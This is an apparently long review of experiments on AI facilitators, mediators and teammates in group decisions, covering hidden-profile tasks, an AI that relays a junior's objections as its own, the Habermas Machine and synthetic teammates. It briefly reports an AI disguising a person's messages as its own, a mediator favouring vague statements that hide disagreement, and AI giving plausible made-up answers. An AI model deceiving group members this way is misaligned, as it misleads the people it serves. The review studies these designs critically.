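Both kinds of facilitator increased success by a statistically significant amount. They also made unanimous votes much more common, but the groups that agreed were right about equally often in all three conditions (65%, 70% and 68%). Nearly all of the gain therefore came from agreement in groups that would otherwise have split, and facilitation led a few more groups to agree on the wrong candidate.

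It is unclear whether individuals chose better, because Córdova and colleagues don't report individual accuracy. A split group can contain no correct votes, one or two, so the share of people who chose A could be anywhere from 33% to 66% without a facilitator, 57% to 70% with a private one, and 57% to 68% with a public one. If every split group had one correct vote, individual accuracy would have risen from 49% to 62% or 63%, an increase about half as large as the one in the headline figure. Facilitation could also have had no effect on individual accuracy, or lowered it slightly.

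Agreement still has value. A hiring committee that can't agree may lose its candidate, and the participants earned a bonus only if they were unanimous and right. But a committee that decides by majority would have less to gain, because two votes for A and one for B would give it the correct decision, even though this experiment would count that result as a failure.

The groups' discussions also suggest that better sharing was not the main cause of the improvement. Córdova and colleagues worked out how many members of each group had seen enough by the end to identify A as the best candidate. At least two members had done so in 23 of the public groups, 18 of the groups without a facilitator and 13 of the private groups. Fifteen of the groups without a facilitator reached a correct unanimous vote. If the public groups had turned their members' knowledge into correct unanimous votes at the same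 rate, only 16 or 17 of them would have succeeded, but 26 did.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from how groups used the information they had. With either kind of facilitator, members wrote almost 60% more messages in support of a candidate than members of unfacilitated groups that wrote as much overall. The summaries may have persuaded people by making the count explicit, or people may have given way to person 1, who preferred A from the start. Giving way would help in this task only by luck, and it would not help in a task where the most persuasive member is wrong. These comparisons involve few groups, and Córdova and colleagues present them as exploratory.

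### Private or public messages

Groups with public and private facilitators had the same success rate, and the differences in how they talked are uncertain. Groups with a public facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about candidate A, compared with 1.9 for groups with a private facilitator and 1.7 for groups with none. Only the difference between having a public facilitator and having none is statistically significant. Groups with a private facilitator repeated facts that all members already knew about half as often as groups without a facilitator, after adjusting for how much they discussed. Repetition was 38% lower with a public facilitator, but that difference falls just short of significance.

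When Córdova and colleagues compared the public and private facilitators directly, they found no significant difference in either disclosure or repetition. Reducing repetition may also do little by itself to improve a group's decision. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups chose the winner of a teaching award, and the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

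The clearest difference was in participants' ratings, which were higher for the public facilitator on all eight questions about its usefulness. Seven of the differences were significant, and the largest, 0.56 points on a five-point scale, was for the feeling of collaborating with it. Some people with private facilitators disliked that each member got different messages, which is understandable because they could not see what the others received.

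Private messages keep the rest of the group from seeing who needed prompting, an advantage that these ratings may not capture. Córdova and colleagues cite earlier research in which private nudges worked better than public ones, and some of GPT-4o's users felt uncomfortable when it called on them in front of the group. An AI could perhaps ask the quiet engineer privately whether she knows anything about the supplier, then put whatever she chooses to share in a summary that everyone can see. Neither experiment tried this combination.

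### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in so many ways that nobody can say for certain why only one of them improved decisions.

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 5 | 3 |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Timing | Every 90 seconds | When a message scored above 70 |
| Messages | Requests to contribute and a tally | Summaries, nudges and devil's advocacy |
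| First preferences | Facts favoured the same wrong option for everyone | Facts favoured a different option for each person, one of them right |
| Rule for the best option | None given | Most exceptional ratings |
| Pay | Flat fee | Bonus for a unanimous correct vote |
| Success | Most members reported that the group chose the best option | All three voted for the best option |

Members' starting preferences probably matter a great deal. When all three members preferred the same wrong pilot, only 7% of the groups that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied found the right one. This rose to 26% when the members disagreed but were all wrong, and to 62% when they disagreed and one was right. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001), in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, used an earlier version of the professor task, in which three people also chose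 among three candidates. According to Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, none of these groups succeeded when all the members began with the same preference, and half did when each preferred a different candidate.

In the city task, a facilitator therefore had to help people discover an option that few of them wanted, whereas in the professor task it mostly had to help two people see that the third was right. Despite this difference, the success rates without a facilitator were nearly identical (31% and 33%), but the two tasks defined success differently. If Córdova and colleagues had counted a majority for A as a success, the rate without a facilitator could have been anywhere from 33% to 83%.

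The different measures also affect how much a facilitator can achieve by encouraging agreement. In the professor task, half of the groups without a facilitator split, so a facilitator that only helped people agree could have raised the success rate. It could not have done so in the city task, because about 90% of the groups were already unanimous about what they had decided.

The explicit scoring rule also helped. Once the group had shared the ratings, person 1 could prove that A was best by counting to four. Nobody could prove in the same way that Eldoron's public transport mattered more than Myloria's nightlife. Many decisions at work are more like the choice of city, because colleagues often agree on the facts but not on how important each one is.

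Group size could matter too. If each person who knows a fact has the same 0.3 chance of mentioning it, a fact everyone knows comes up 66% of the time in a group of three and 83% of the time in a group of five, while a fact only one person knows comes up 30% of the time in both. Larger groups also have to fit more people's contributions into the same amount of time.

The type of message is a plausible cause because GPT-4o was not told to challenge an early favourite, and the city groups needed that challenge. In the professor task, 56% of people with a private facilitator and 76% of those with a public one saw a devil's-advocate message. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that when people played devil's advocate, groups made better decisions but had more personal friction, and notes that the benefit may shrink when the best option is harder to find.

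GPT-5 is also a stronger model than GPT-4o, and it sent messages when it judged them useful instead of at fixed times. But Córdova and colleagues did not test a version with fixed timing, an older model or only one kind of message, so they can't show that any of these features caused the facilitator's success. Running their facilitator on the city task would be the most informative next step. If it failed there, its earlier success was probably due to the easier task. If it worked, researchers could remove one feature at a time to see which mattered. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which might write better summaries, but group members would still tend to stick to their first preferences.

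The professor task also compared GPT-5 only with no help, so a shared table where each person typed in their ratings might have worked just as well. Simple methods sometimes help. Nicholson and colleagues asked groups in a hiring task to imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong and to explain why, and this improved both information sharing and decisions. But the one-time message in the city task did not help.

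### Strangers with nothing to hide

In both experiments, strangers met once in a text chat and made a decision that would not affect them afterwards. Established teams might need less help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale (1996) gave groups of three a murder mystery. When members held different clues, groups that included people who knew each other did better than groups of strangers, because they were more likely to pool what they knew. Strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. A facilitator tested only on strangers could look more useful than it would be in a team whose members already ask each other for information. It might also be less effective in a team with a boss, where members have to weigh a devil's-advocate message against what the boss wants.

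Higher stakes could also change the results in either direction. The most anyone could gain from a right answer was the $1.50 bonus in the professor task. People choosing a colleague they will work with for ten years have more reason to share what they know, but also more reason to argue for their favourite.

The participants also had no motive to keep facts to themselves. Toma and Butera, in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, point out that members of real groups often compete as well as cooperate. The manager may know that next year's budget will shrink and not want the designer to find out before the prototype is approved. A nudge designed for people who have forgotten to mention something, or are too shy to, would probably not make the manager reveal this. The manager might instead give a vague or false answer, which the next summary would repeat to everyone as fact.

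Sometimes the manager would be right to stay silent, for example if the budget figure is confidential. A facilitator that treats every unshared fact as a problem would then pressure the manager to break an access rule. To avoid this, it would need information about which facts people are free to share. Neither experiment included facts that people weren't allowed to share.

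## Can AI support dissent and settle disagreements without taking over?

Suppose the designer and the manager finally agree to order the prototype, but the quiet engineer thinks its casing will crack. She is junior and outnumbered, and the manager writes her appraisal, so she may say nothing, or agree aloud while privately disagreeing, which psychologists call compliance. An AI could help by raising its own objections, or by presenting hers as its own. Presenting hers would hide her name, but her colleagues could still guess that the objection came from her.

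### One junior and three seniors

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested both methods with 96 Korean adults in 24 groups of four. Each group talked by text chat. Three randomly chosen members were seniors and the fourth was a junior, and a label next to every message showed the writer's rank. The seniors also decided whether the junior would get a bonus. The researchers told juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation, but everyone received the same amount.

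Each group had 20 minutes to choose a team leader to promote and another 20 to choose a contractor. The researchers told seniors to protect the company's stability, which favoured a safe option, and told juniors to prove their worth with a bold decision, which favoured a risky one. Their ratings followed these instructions. In the promotion task, for example, seniors rated the safe option 5.3 out of 7 on average, and juniors rated the risky one 6.0.

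Every group did one task without AI. For the other task, 12 groups had the first of these AI systems and 12 had the second, both built on GPT-4o:

- **Counterarguments:** every eight turns, the AI gently questioned the majority's view.
- **Relayed messages:** the junior could also write privately to the AI, which reworded the message and posted it as its own. If the junior sent nothing, the AI posted its own counterarguments, so that seniors could not tell the two apart. Only the junior knew about this feature.

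The table shows the juniors' averages. Psychological safety here means feeling free to disagree with the group.

| Juniors | No AI | Counterarguments | Relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1 to 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

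Juniors felt no safer with the counterarguments, but they felt less marginalised and were more satisfied. The relay worsened all three ratings. Juniors sent no more messages with the relay than before, although Lee and colleagues say that it increased participation. Juniors typed more, but the increase isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Neither system seems to have given juniors much power. The groups' decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time, and the seniors' own ratings hardly changed.

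The interviews suggest why the relay backfired. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." If the AI had come up with the counterargument itself, the junior lost nothing when seniors ignored it, and she still seemed to have an ally. But when they ignored a message the AI had relayed for her, she knew they had dismissed her idea, and she couldn't defend it without revealing that it was hers. Juniors also had to follow two conversations at once and wait for the AI's next turn, and one complained that the AI made her idea sound too formal.

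Only 12 juniors used each system, so the size of these effects is very uncertain. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an earlier report by the same team, contains nearly identical interview remarks, so it probably describes the same experiment and isn't independent confirmation. The juniors risked only a small bonus, whereas someone who could lose their job for disagreeing might rather be ignored than identified. Lee and colleagues accept that a relay could still be useful in such a workplace.

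### Guessing who is behind a message

The relay could keep the junior anonymous partly because the seniors didn't know the relay existed. In a real company, they would probably find out. Since the group had only one likely dissenter, seniors who worked out that a message came from a person would also know which person.

Suppose the junior's teammates know about the relay, and half of the AI's messages come from her. One message raises a worry that she has hinted at before. If 60% of her messages and 20% of the AI's own would raise that worry, the chance that she wrote this one is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. Rewording hides her style but not what she knows, so if she alone tested the casing, any message that mentions the test will identify her.

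The AI could protect her better by posting more counterarguments of its own. If only one message in ten came from her, the same calculation would give 25%. But her objection would then be mixed in with nine from the AI, and seniors who already ignore the AI would have even less reason to read them. A vaguer message would also be safer for her but easier to dismiss.

Lee and colleagues did not measure whether seniors guessed who was behind a message, so the experiment doesn't show how well the disguise worked. A disguise can also damage trust. Jannach, Delić and colleagues warn in *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) that making group members anonymous might reduce conformity but make the system less credible. Seniors who discovered that some of the AI's objections came from the junior member could reasonably feel deceived.

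Lee and colleagues suggest letting the junior edit each message and choose when the AI posts it. They also suggest requiring a short reply from every member before the group can vote, so that nobody can ignore an objection. They haven't tested either idea, but the second seems promising because it addresses the seniors' indifference, which better disguises would not.

### Arguing with the group or with its AI

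Counterarguments are less risky for the junior, but whether they improve decisions is less clear. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had 350 people in 120 small groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group received a prediction from an AI other than the devil's advocate, which was right 66% of the time overall. The researchers had deliberately left most Black defendants with few previous crimes out of the predicting AI's training data, by removing those with fewer than ten, and its predictions were right for only 48% of such defendants.

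Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, GPT-3.5 argued against either the majority's first opinion or the AI's prediction. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout. When it took part throughout, it replied to a new message only if it classified the message as analysing the case and agreeing with the view it was arguing against.

Only the interactive version that argued against the AI made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which is six or seven percentage points if groups are normally right about 60% of the time. This is weak evidence, because the result barely reached significance (p = 0.047) and the researchers tested four designs on several outcomes. The improvement came mainly from ordinary cases and was not reliable for the defendants the AI handled worst.

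Arguing against the majority had no significant effect in either version. But only 17 groups had the interactive version, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's arguments were not persuasive enough, or that challenging people's opinions made them less willing to talk. Newer models argue better, but Córdova and colleagues did not test GPT-5's devil's-advocate messages in isolation.

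The most accurate groups also rated their own performance lowest. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate. In the study of seniors and juniors, counterarguments raised the juniors' satisfaction but did little to change decisions. The results likely differ because the AI gave an isolated junior an ally, whereas it gave the groups judging defendants more to argue about.

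### The Habermas Machine

A mediator tries to find something that both sides can accept. Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the UK. The participants, usually in groups of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

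The members never talk to each other directly. The process has five steps:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A reward model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the drafts. Unlike the usual reward models for chatbots, it scores each draft separately for each person.
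4. An election rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats this to produce several winners, which the members then rank themselves.
5. Members privately criticise the top statement. The machine uses their criticisms to write new drafts, and the members vote again.

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and making one member of each the mediator. These mediators had training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement, but they were not professionals. Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's in 56% of comparisons. The machine's statements were longer (126 words compared with 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers accounted for length.

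Outside raters found the machine's statements somewhat clearer than an amateur mediator's and better at capturing the majority's view. The paper's summary also reports higher ratings for fairness, but its detailed results show no significant difference in ratings of whether the statements were a fair summary or included the minority's view.

Criticism from members improved the statements. In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the new drafts ignored the criticisms. Members ranked those drafts lower than the ones that used the criticisms.

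### Did people agree, or did the wording hide the conflict?

If the engineer wants another test and the manager wants to order now, a mediator could write, "We will order the prototype as soon as it is responsible to do so." Both could endorse this and still disagree about whether to order now. Designing a machine to maximise endorsement favours vague sentences like this one.

Some of the experiment's results suggest that more than this happened. Before and after the discussions, people rated a separate statement about each issue, such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers scored each group's agreement as the difference between the percentages on the two sides, so a group split four to one scored 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five with nobody neutral, one person switching to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to about one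 such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Agreement did not rise in 75 other groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. Mediation therefore seems to have changed some people's positions, and a statement that was merely vague and easy to endorse could not have done that. But groups also moved closer together when a human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from private mediation in general rather than from AI. The researchers measured positions immediately afterwards, so the changes may not have lasted.

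Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure over three weeks with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population and found a similar rise in agreement. Views shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. The replication is useful, but the same team ran it.

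Another kind of AI help can improve a discussion without changing what people think. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in an online conversation about a divisive policy an assistant that suggested ways to word messages. The person's partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed their position on the policy. An assistant like this may suit a team that needs to stay on good terms while someone else makes the decision.

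### Do minority views survive?

After mediation, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. This overall shift toward the majority isn't necessarily unfair, since the majority may have had better arguments.

The researchers also estimated how much weight the statements gave each side, using a language model to place every opinion and statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing. Minorities made up 29% of members on average. They had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so their criticisms seem to have had an effect. But the measure is rough, because people's positions on the line explained only 41% of the variation in their own ratings of the issue. It also can't show whether a revised statement included a particular objection. A statement could move toward the engineer's side by sounding more cautious without mentioning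 the casing.

These figures are also averages. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, point out that the machine's election rule lets even a slight majority override a minority. Suppose five colleagues rank three statements:

| Statement | Three colleagues | Two colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Order the prototype now | 1st | 3rd |
| Order it after one more test | 2nd | 1st |
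| Order it next year | 3rd | 2nd |

"Order now" beats every other option by three votes to two, so it wins under the Schulze method, even though two people rank it last. Most people would call "order it after one more test" the common ground.

Chooi and colleagues propose giving every minority a veto in proportion to its size. A group that makes up a share s of the members can block a statement if they all prefer more than 1 − s of the alternatives to it. Here the two colleagues are 40% of the team, so they can block "order now" if they both prefer more than 60% of the statements to it, and they prefer two of the three, or 67%. All five members prefer the compromise, "order it after one more test", to "order it next year", so together they can block the latter, but no group can block the compromise.

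In tests with preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people, the Schulze method, a ranked voting system, sometimes picked statements that a sizeable minority could have blocked under a veto rule. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly usually avoided this problem, but did worse when they were poorly matched to the population. Nobody has shown that real groups would be happier with the veto rule.

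The veto also depends on which drafts the model writes. If 99 of 100 drafts are neutral and one insults a minority, any group larger than 1% that ranks the insult last can block it. If most of the drafts are insulting, the same group may have too few better drafts to block any of the insulting ones. So someone still has to choose a model whose drafts everyone accepts as a fair starting point.

### Is a mediator ever neutral?

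Tessler and colleagues checked whether the language model's own leanings had shifted people's views. Groups that saw more statements on one side of an issue were not significantly more likely to move to that side. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a small effect, and the test didn't cover other kinds of influence, such as what a mediator leaves out.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. It also reports Palomo Hernández's point that the training data, the target and the voting rule each reflect a view of what deliberation is for. Even giving everyone an equal vote is a choice, and it may conflict with a company's rule that the manager decides on spending.

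The machine's designers defend it in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They say a statement of common ground can record disagreement as well as agreement, which would help a team see what it still has to decide. People can also accept an outcome they dislike because they think the process was fair. The machine only makes proposals, which members can criticise or reject, and participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

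This is a good answer to the claim that an AI mediator has to hide conflict, but a weaker defence of the machine they tested, which was trained to write statements people would endorse rather than to describe their disagreements accurately. If a vague statement gets more support than an accurate account of the dispute, the machine will tend to pick the vague one. A team could check for this with separate questions like those Liu and colleagues used, asking each member what the statement commits them to do.

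The designers also acknowledge that the reward model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would be like miscounting their votes. They suggest showing people the rankings it predicts for them so that they can correct mistakes. Another weakness they acknowledge is that members may misstate their opinions to pull the statement toward their own view. Members can't exaggerate how strongly they feel in a ranking, but they can still misreport what they prefer.

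Members of a real team would also have less privacy than the strangers in the experiment. The machine doesn't name anyone, but if four colleagues want to order the prototype and only the engineer objects, a sentence beginning "one of us is concerned about the casing" will identify her. Leaving the sentence out would protect her but remove her objection. She should at least approve it before anyone else reads it.

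Private mediation also means that colleagues don't practise disagreeing with one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, on the Communications of the ACM's blog, argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation, and the designers accept that private mediation may do little to build trust or empathy. Two successors from 2026 take opposite approaches. *Habermolt* has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and writing take up too much of their time. *Agora* uses AI characters based on real people's views to teach users to find consensus themselves. *Agora*'s approach seems more useful for a team that has to keep working together, since the engineer and the manager will have other disagreements.

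## What happens to unspoken coordination and shared memory when an AI joins a team?

The facilitators and mediators described so far help people on a team deal with one another. An AI can also take over one of the team's jobs, which changes how everyone else has to work. Suppose the colleague who orders parts for the prototype always warns the engineer, before she asks, when a supplier is running late. An AI that takes over the ordering may be faster but never give that warning. The team would then lose some of its tacit coordination. It would also lose part of its transactive memory, because everyone knew to ask that colleague about suppliers and nobody yet knows what the AI can answer.

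### The synthetic pilot

In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (2016), Cooke, Demir and McNeese replaced the pilot in a simulated three-person drone crew with a computer program. Cooke, a psychologist, argues that team cognition resides in interaction, and the task depends heavily on it. To photograph each target, the navigator tells the pilot what restrictions apply, the pilot and the photographer agree on a height and speed, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good. They communicate only by typed message. If information arrives late, the drone has to linger at the target, so a good teammate sends it before anyone asks.

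The Air Force Research Laboratory built the synthetic pilot from about 2,400 rules, using a computer model of how people remember and act. The program had trouble with the many ways people phrase things, so its crewmates had to follow a template when writing to it. Ten crews flew with this program, ten with a novice human pilot, and ten with an experimenter who played an experienced pilot, following a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

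| Average for each kind of crew | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Experienced pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates sent | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Questions about others' status, fifth mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |

Crews with the synthetic pilot took longer to get a good photograph than crews with a novice, but their mission scores were not significantly different. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) reached the same conclusion when they published the experiment as *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*. The scores may make the synthetic pilot look better than it was. In four missions, technical faults stopped it from interacting with its crewmates, and the researchers replaced those scores with statistical estimates, although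 a human pilot who stopped answering would have been considered a bad one.

The program seems to have been poor at anticipating what its crewmates needed. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* explains that effective teams in this task send more information than they request, a sign that members foresee one another's needs. Crews with the synthetic pilot sent the fewest updates. Cooke and colleagues also point out that these crews, unlike the others, did not ask questions less often with practice, and take this as a sign that unspoken coordination was not developing. That evidence is weaker because crews with the synthetic pilot asked fewer questions in their first mission than novice crews did in their last, so the number had little room to fall. They may have asked so few because the template made asking awkward.

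The experienced pilot's crews scored 60% higher than the novice crews, and only their scores improved over the missions. That pilot followed a script, so much of the benefit of anticipation in this task seems to come from a routine that a program could also follow. The experienced pilot's crews also had about four times the novice crews' odds of successfully handling surprises, such as a new target. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* reports that mixed crews of people and machines cope worse with unexpected events than human crews do, and attributes this to the machines' lack of anticipation. In these missions, crews with the synthetic pilot handled the fewest surprises, but the difference from the novice crews was not statistically significant.

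People might also behave differently just because they believe a teammate is a machine. To test this, Cooke and colleagues had earlier given 20 crews a human pilot and told half of them that the pilot was synthetic. The two groups scored about the same. Those told the pilot was synthetic rated the pilot as a better teammate and made 696 suggestions to one another, compared with 511 in the other crews. The researchers interpret the extra suggestions as a need to control the machine, although the overall difference wasn't statistically significant. The test may not have worked well, because 90% of the people told the pilot was synthetic later said they had suspected a human. The question was leading, so nobody knows how many really had.

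### A better player and a worse team

The synthetic pilot was worse at flying than the novices. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2023) used an AI replacement that was clearly better than most of the people it could replace, but the teams still did worse.

In *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (Harvard Business Review, 2024), Kogut describes an experiment in which researchers had 110 pairs play a Nintendo game. Each pair had a minute to collect ingredients for a recipe. Two pairs shared the screen, so all four players had to avoid bumping into one another. After six rounds, the researchers replaced one member of some pairs with the game's computer player for another six. When players were tested individually, the computer player collected 7.5 ingredients per round, compared with 6.4 for the average person, and only 3% of people beat it.

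In the first round after a computer player replaced one person, pairs collected 8% fewer ingredients than unchanged pairs. The gap was about half as large over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last round. If only individual skill mattered, replacing an average person with the computer would have raised a pair's total from 12.8 to 13.9 per round, or about 9%.

A loss of coordination is one explanation. According to Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance*, people became worse at anticipating one another's movements and bumped into each other more. But they also trusted the computer less, and surveys suggested they were less motivated. Although a better score earned the whole team a bonus, 84% said they preferred a human partner. The quick recovery fits the coordination explanation somewhat better, because people can learn a new partner's habits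 in a few minutes, but there is no obvious reason for motivation to return so soon.

The pairs next to a changed pair also did worse in the first round, even though both their members were still human. Evaluating only the pair with the AI would have missed this decline. An ordinary change of partner doesn't seem to explain it. The researchers also brought in new human players, according to an early abstract of *Super Mario Meets AI*, and Kogut says that only the AI's arrival disrupted the neighbouring pair.

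Highly skilled players adapted best, and their teams collected slightly more ingredients with the AI than before. Kogut therefore advises companies to introduce AI among their most skilled workers, but six minutes of play with an AI is weak evidence for that advice. The short duration could also make the problem look larger or smaller than it is. For a team that keeps the same AI for a year, a bad first week might hardly matter. But if every software update changes how the AI behaves, people may have to relearn how to anticipate it each time.

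### When a random move helps

An unpredictable teammate can sometimes help a group coordinate. In 2017, Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis published an experiment where 4,000 people played a colouring game in networks of 20. Each player had to choose a different colour from their neighbours, and could see only those neighbours. In some networks, three of the players were bots. When the bots had central positions and chose a colour at random 10% of the time, the typical group solved the puzzle in less than half the usual time.

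A small example shows why random choices can help. Suppose there are two colours. Ana and Ben are neighbours, and each has two other neighbours who are connected to nobody else. Ana and Ben are both blue and the other four are red, so there is one clash. If Ana switches to red, she will clash with two people instead of one, and the same is true for Ben. A sensible player in either position therefore won't switch, and the clash remains.

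If Ana is a bot that randomly switches to red, her two outer neighbours clash with her. Each can fix this by switching to blue, and then nobody clashes. The random move briefly made things worse, but it gave other people a reason to change. A bot that switched too often would undo this benefit by breaking arrangements that already worked.

This is compatible with the video-game result because the two games posed different problems. In the colouring game, players could see what a neighbour had done and then respond, and the group got stuck because nobody wanted to move. In the Nintendo game, players had to predict where a partner was about to go. Surgical teams usually have to predict as well, so a nurse who handed over a random instrument 10% of the time would hinder them. A design team that keeps returning to the same rejected options may be closer to the colouring game.

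An AI can also take over the coordination. Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, gave people automatic steering in a coordination experiment. Unlike the noisy bots, which gave people more reason to adjust to their neighbours, the steering reduced people's need to coordinate with one another and shifted their focus toward self-interest. More realistic surroundings had the opposite effect, but the steering's effect outweighed it when people had both.

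### Can an AI be part of a team's memory?

A colleague is part of a team's transactive memory if the others know what she knows, trust it and can get it from her when they need it. An AI could meet these conditions, and some evidence from hospitals suggests it can help. Bienefeld and colleagues studied intensive-care teams with access to an AI diagnostic agent. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) recounts that teams that drew on the AI's knowledge proposed more new hypotheses and spoke up more often, but only if they were already performing well. The AI may have helped strong teams think, or these teams may have been better at knowing when to consult it.

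Gupta and colleagues go further in their research agenda, COHUMAIN (collective human-machine intelligence). They treat people and AI as one system with collective memory, attention and reasoning, and ask how AI affects each. Separating the three is useful because a weakness in one can waste a gain in another. For example, an AI may have stored the fact that the supplier closes in August, but this doesn't help the team if nobody thinks to ask about it before fixing the schedule. COHUMAIN is a plan for future research, though, and doesn't establish that such a system works.

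Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, are more sceptical. They interviewed 14 people who regularly use generative AI for work, individually rather than as part of a team. The interviewees had a fairly clear idea of what the AI was good at, but the AI had little information about them and lost it when they opened a new chat. The interviewees trusted it to polish text they had already checked, but verified its facts. It also rarely took the initiative, whereas a colleague who needed their expertise would ask them.

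Meske and colleagues conclude that generative AI lacks lasting metamemory, or knowledge of what one knows and where to find the rest. An engineer who doesn't know when the supplier closes can say so and name someone who does, but an AI may give a plausible date instead. One interviewee complained that it acts "as if it knows everything, even when it doesn't". If an AI can't tell what it knows, the team can't rely on it to say when someone should ask a colleague. Most of the paper's argument, however, concerns a different weakness, the AI's failure to keep track of what other people know.

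Hopf and colleagues argue that people include an intelligent agent in their transactive memory once it has shown enough mastery of a task, especially if the task is complex. If so, the AI doesn't need to be able to assess its own limits, as long as the people know them. Teams have long used filing cabinets as memory, and a filing cabinet can't keep track of its own contents either.

But unlike a filing cabinet, an AI can make up information it doesn't have, so that reply depends on how well people know where the AI is reliable. Suppose it answers 95% of questions about materials correctly and 55% of questions about suppliers, and its answers sound equally confident on both. A team that knows these figures can use the answers about materials and check the ones about suppliers, while a team that knows only the 75% average will waste time checking the former and trust too many wrong answers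 among the latter.

The complaint about forgetting is also partly out of date. Claude Tag, for example, keeps notes for each Slack channel and can follow up on discussions without being asked. Notes like these could include a lasting list of who knows what, though someone would have to keep the list accurate.

Akgun and Toker surveyed 891 students in the United States and Türkiye about how they divide work with an AI. Students who were more familiar with generative AI were more likely to report thinking critically about its output, but only to the extent that they also divided the work with it deliberately or reworked what it produced. Critical thinking had essentially no relation to how credible students found the AI, with a correlation of .03. Its correlation with deliberate division of work was only .17, which accounts for about 3% of the differences between students. The survey measured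 critical thinking with a single yes-or-no question about students' own behaviour, and it can't show what caused what. The results are a reason to consider how a team uses an AI as well as how much the team trusts it, but the survey included no questions about colleagues.

An AI can also weaken the memory that teammates already share. Meske and colleagues report that their interviewees often ask an AI before they ask a person. If everyone does this, they have fewer chances to learn what their colleagues know, and they may end up knowing the same things. Meske and colleagues cite an experiment by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made people more accurate but reduced the knowledge that only some of them had. The advice helped small groups but could make larger groups do worse.

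Some arithmetic shows how both can happen. Suppose each member of a team is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and the team decides by majority vote. A team of three is right 78% of the time and a team of five 84%. If everyone instead repeats the advice of an AI that is right 80% of the time, each member becomes more accurate. The team of three also improves slightly, but the team of five gets worse because its vote no longer combines independent judgments.

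### One person with an AI, or a team with one?

Many studies of AI and teamwork examine one person who uses an AI instead of a colleague. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble in 2024, allows a comparison between that arrangement and a team that uses AI. In the experiment, 791 employees spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units. Some worked alone and others worked in pairs of one commercial and one research specialist. About half of each group had a tool based on GPT-4. Expert judges rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

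| Who did the work | Quality, compared with one person without AI | Rated in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person | – | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

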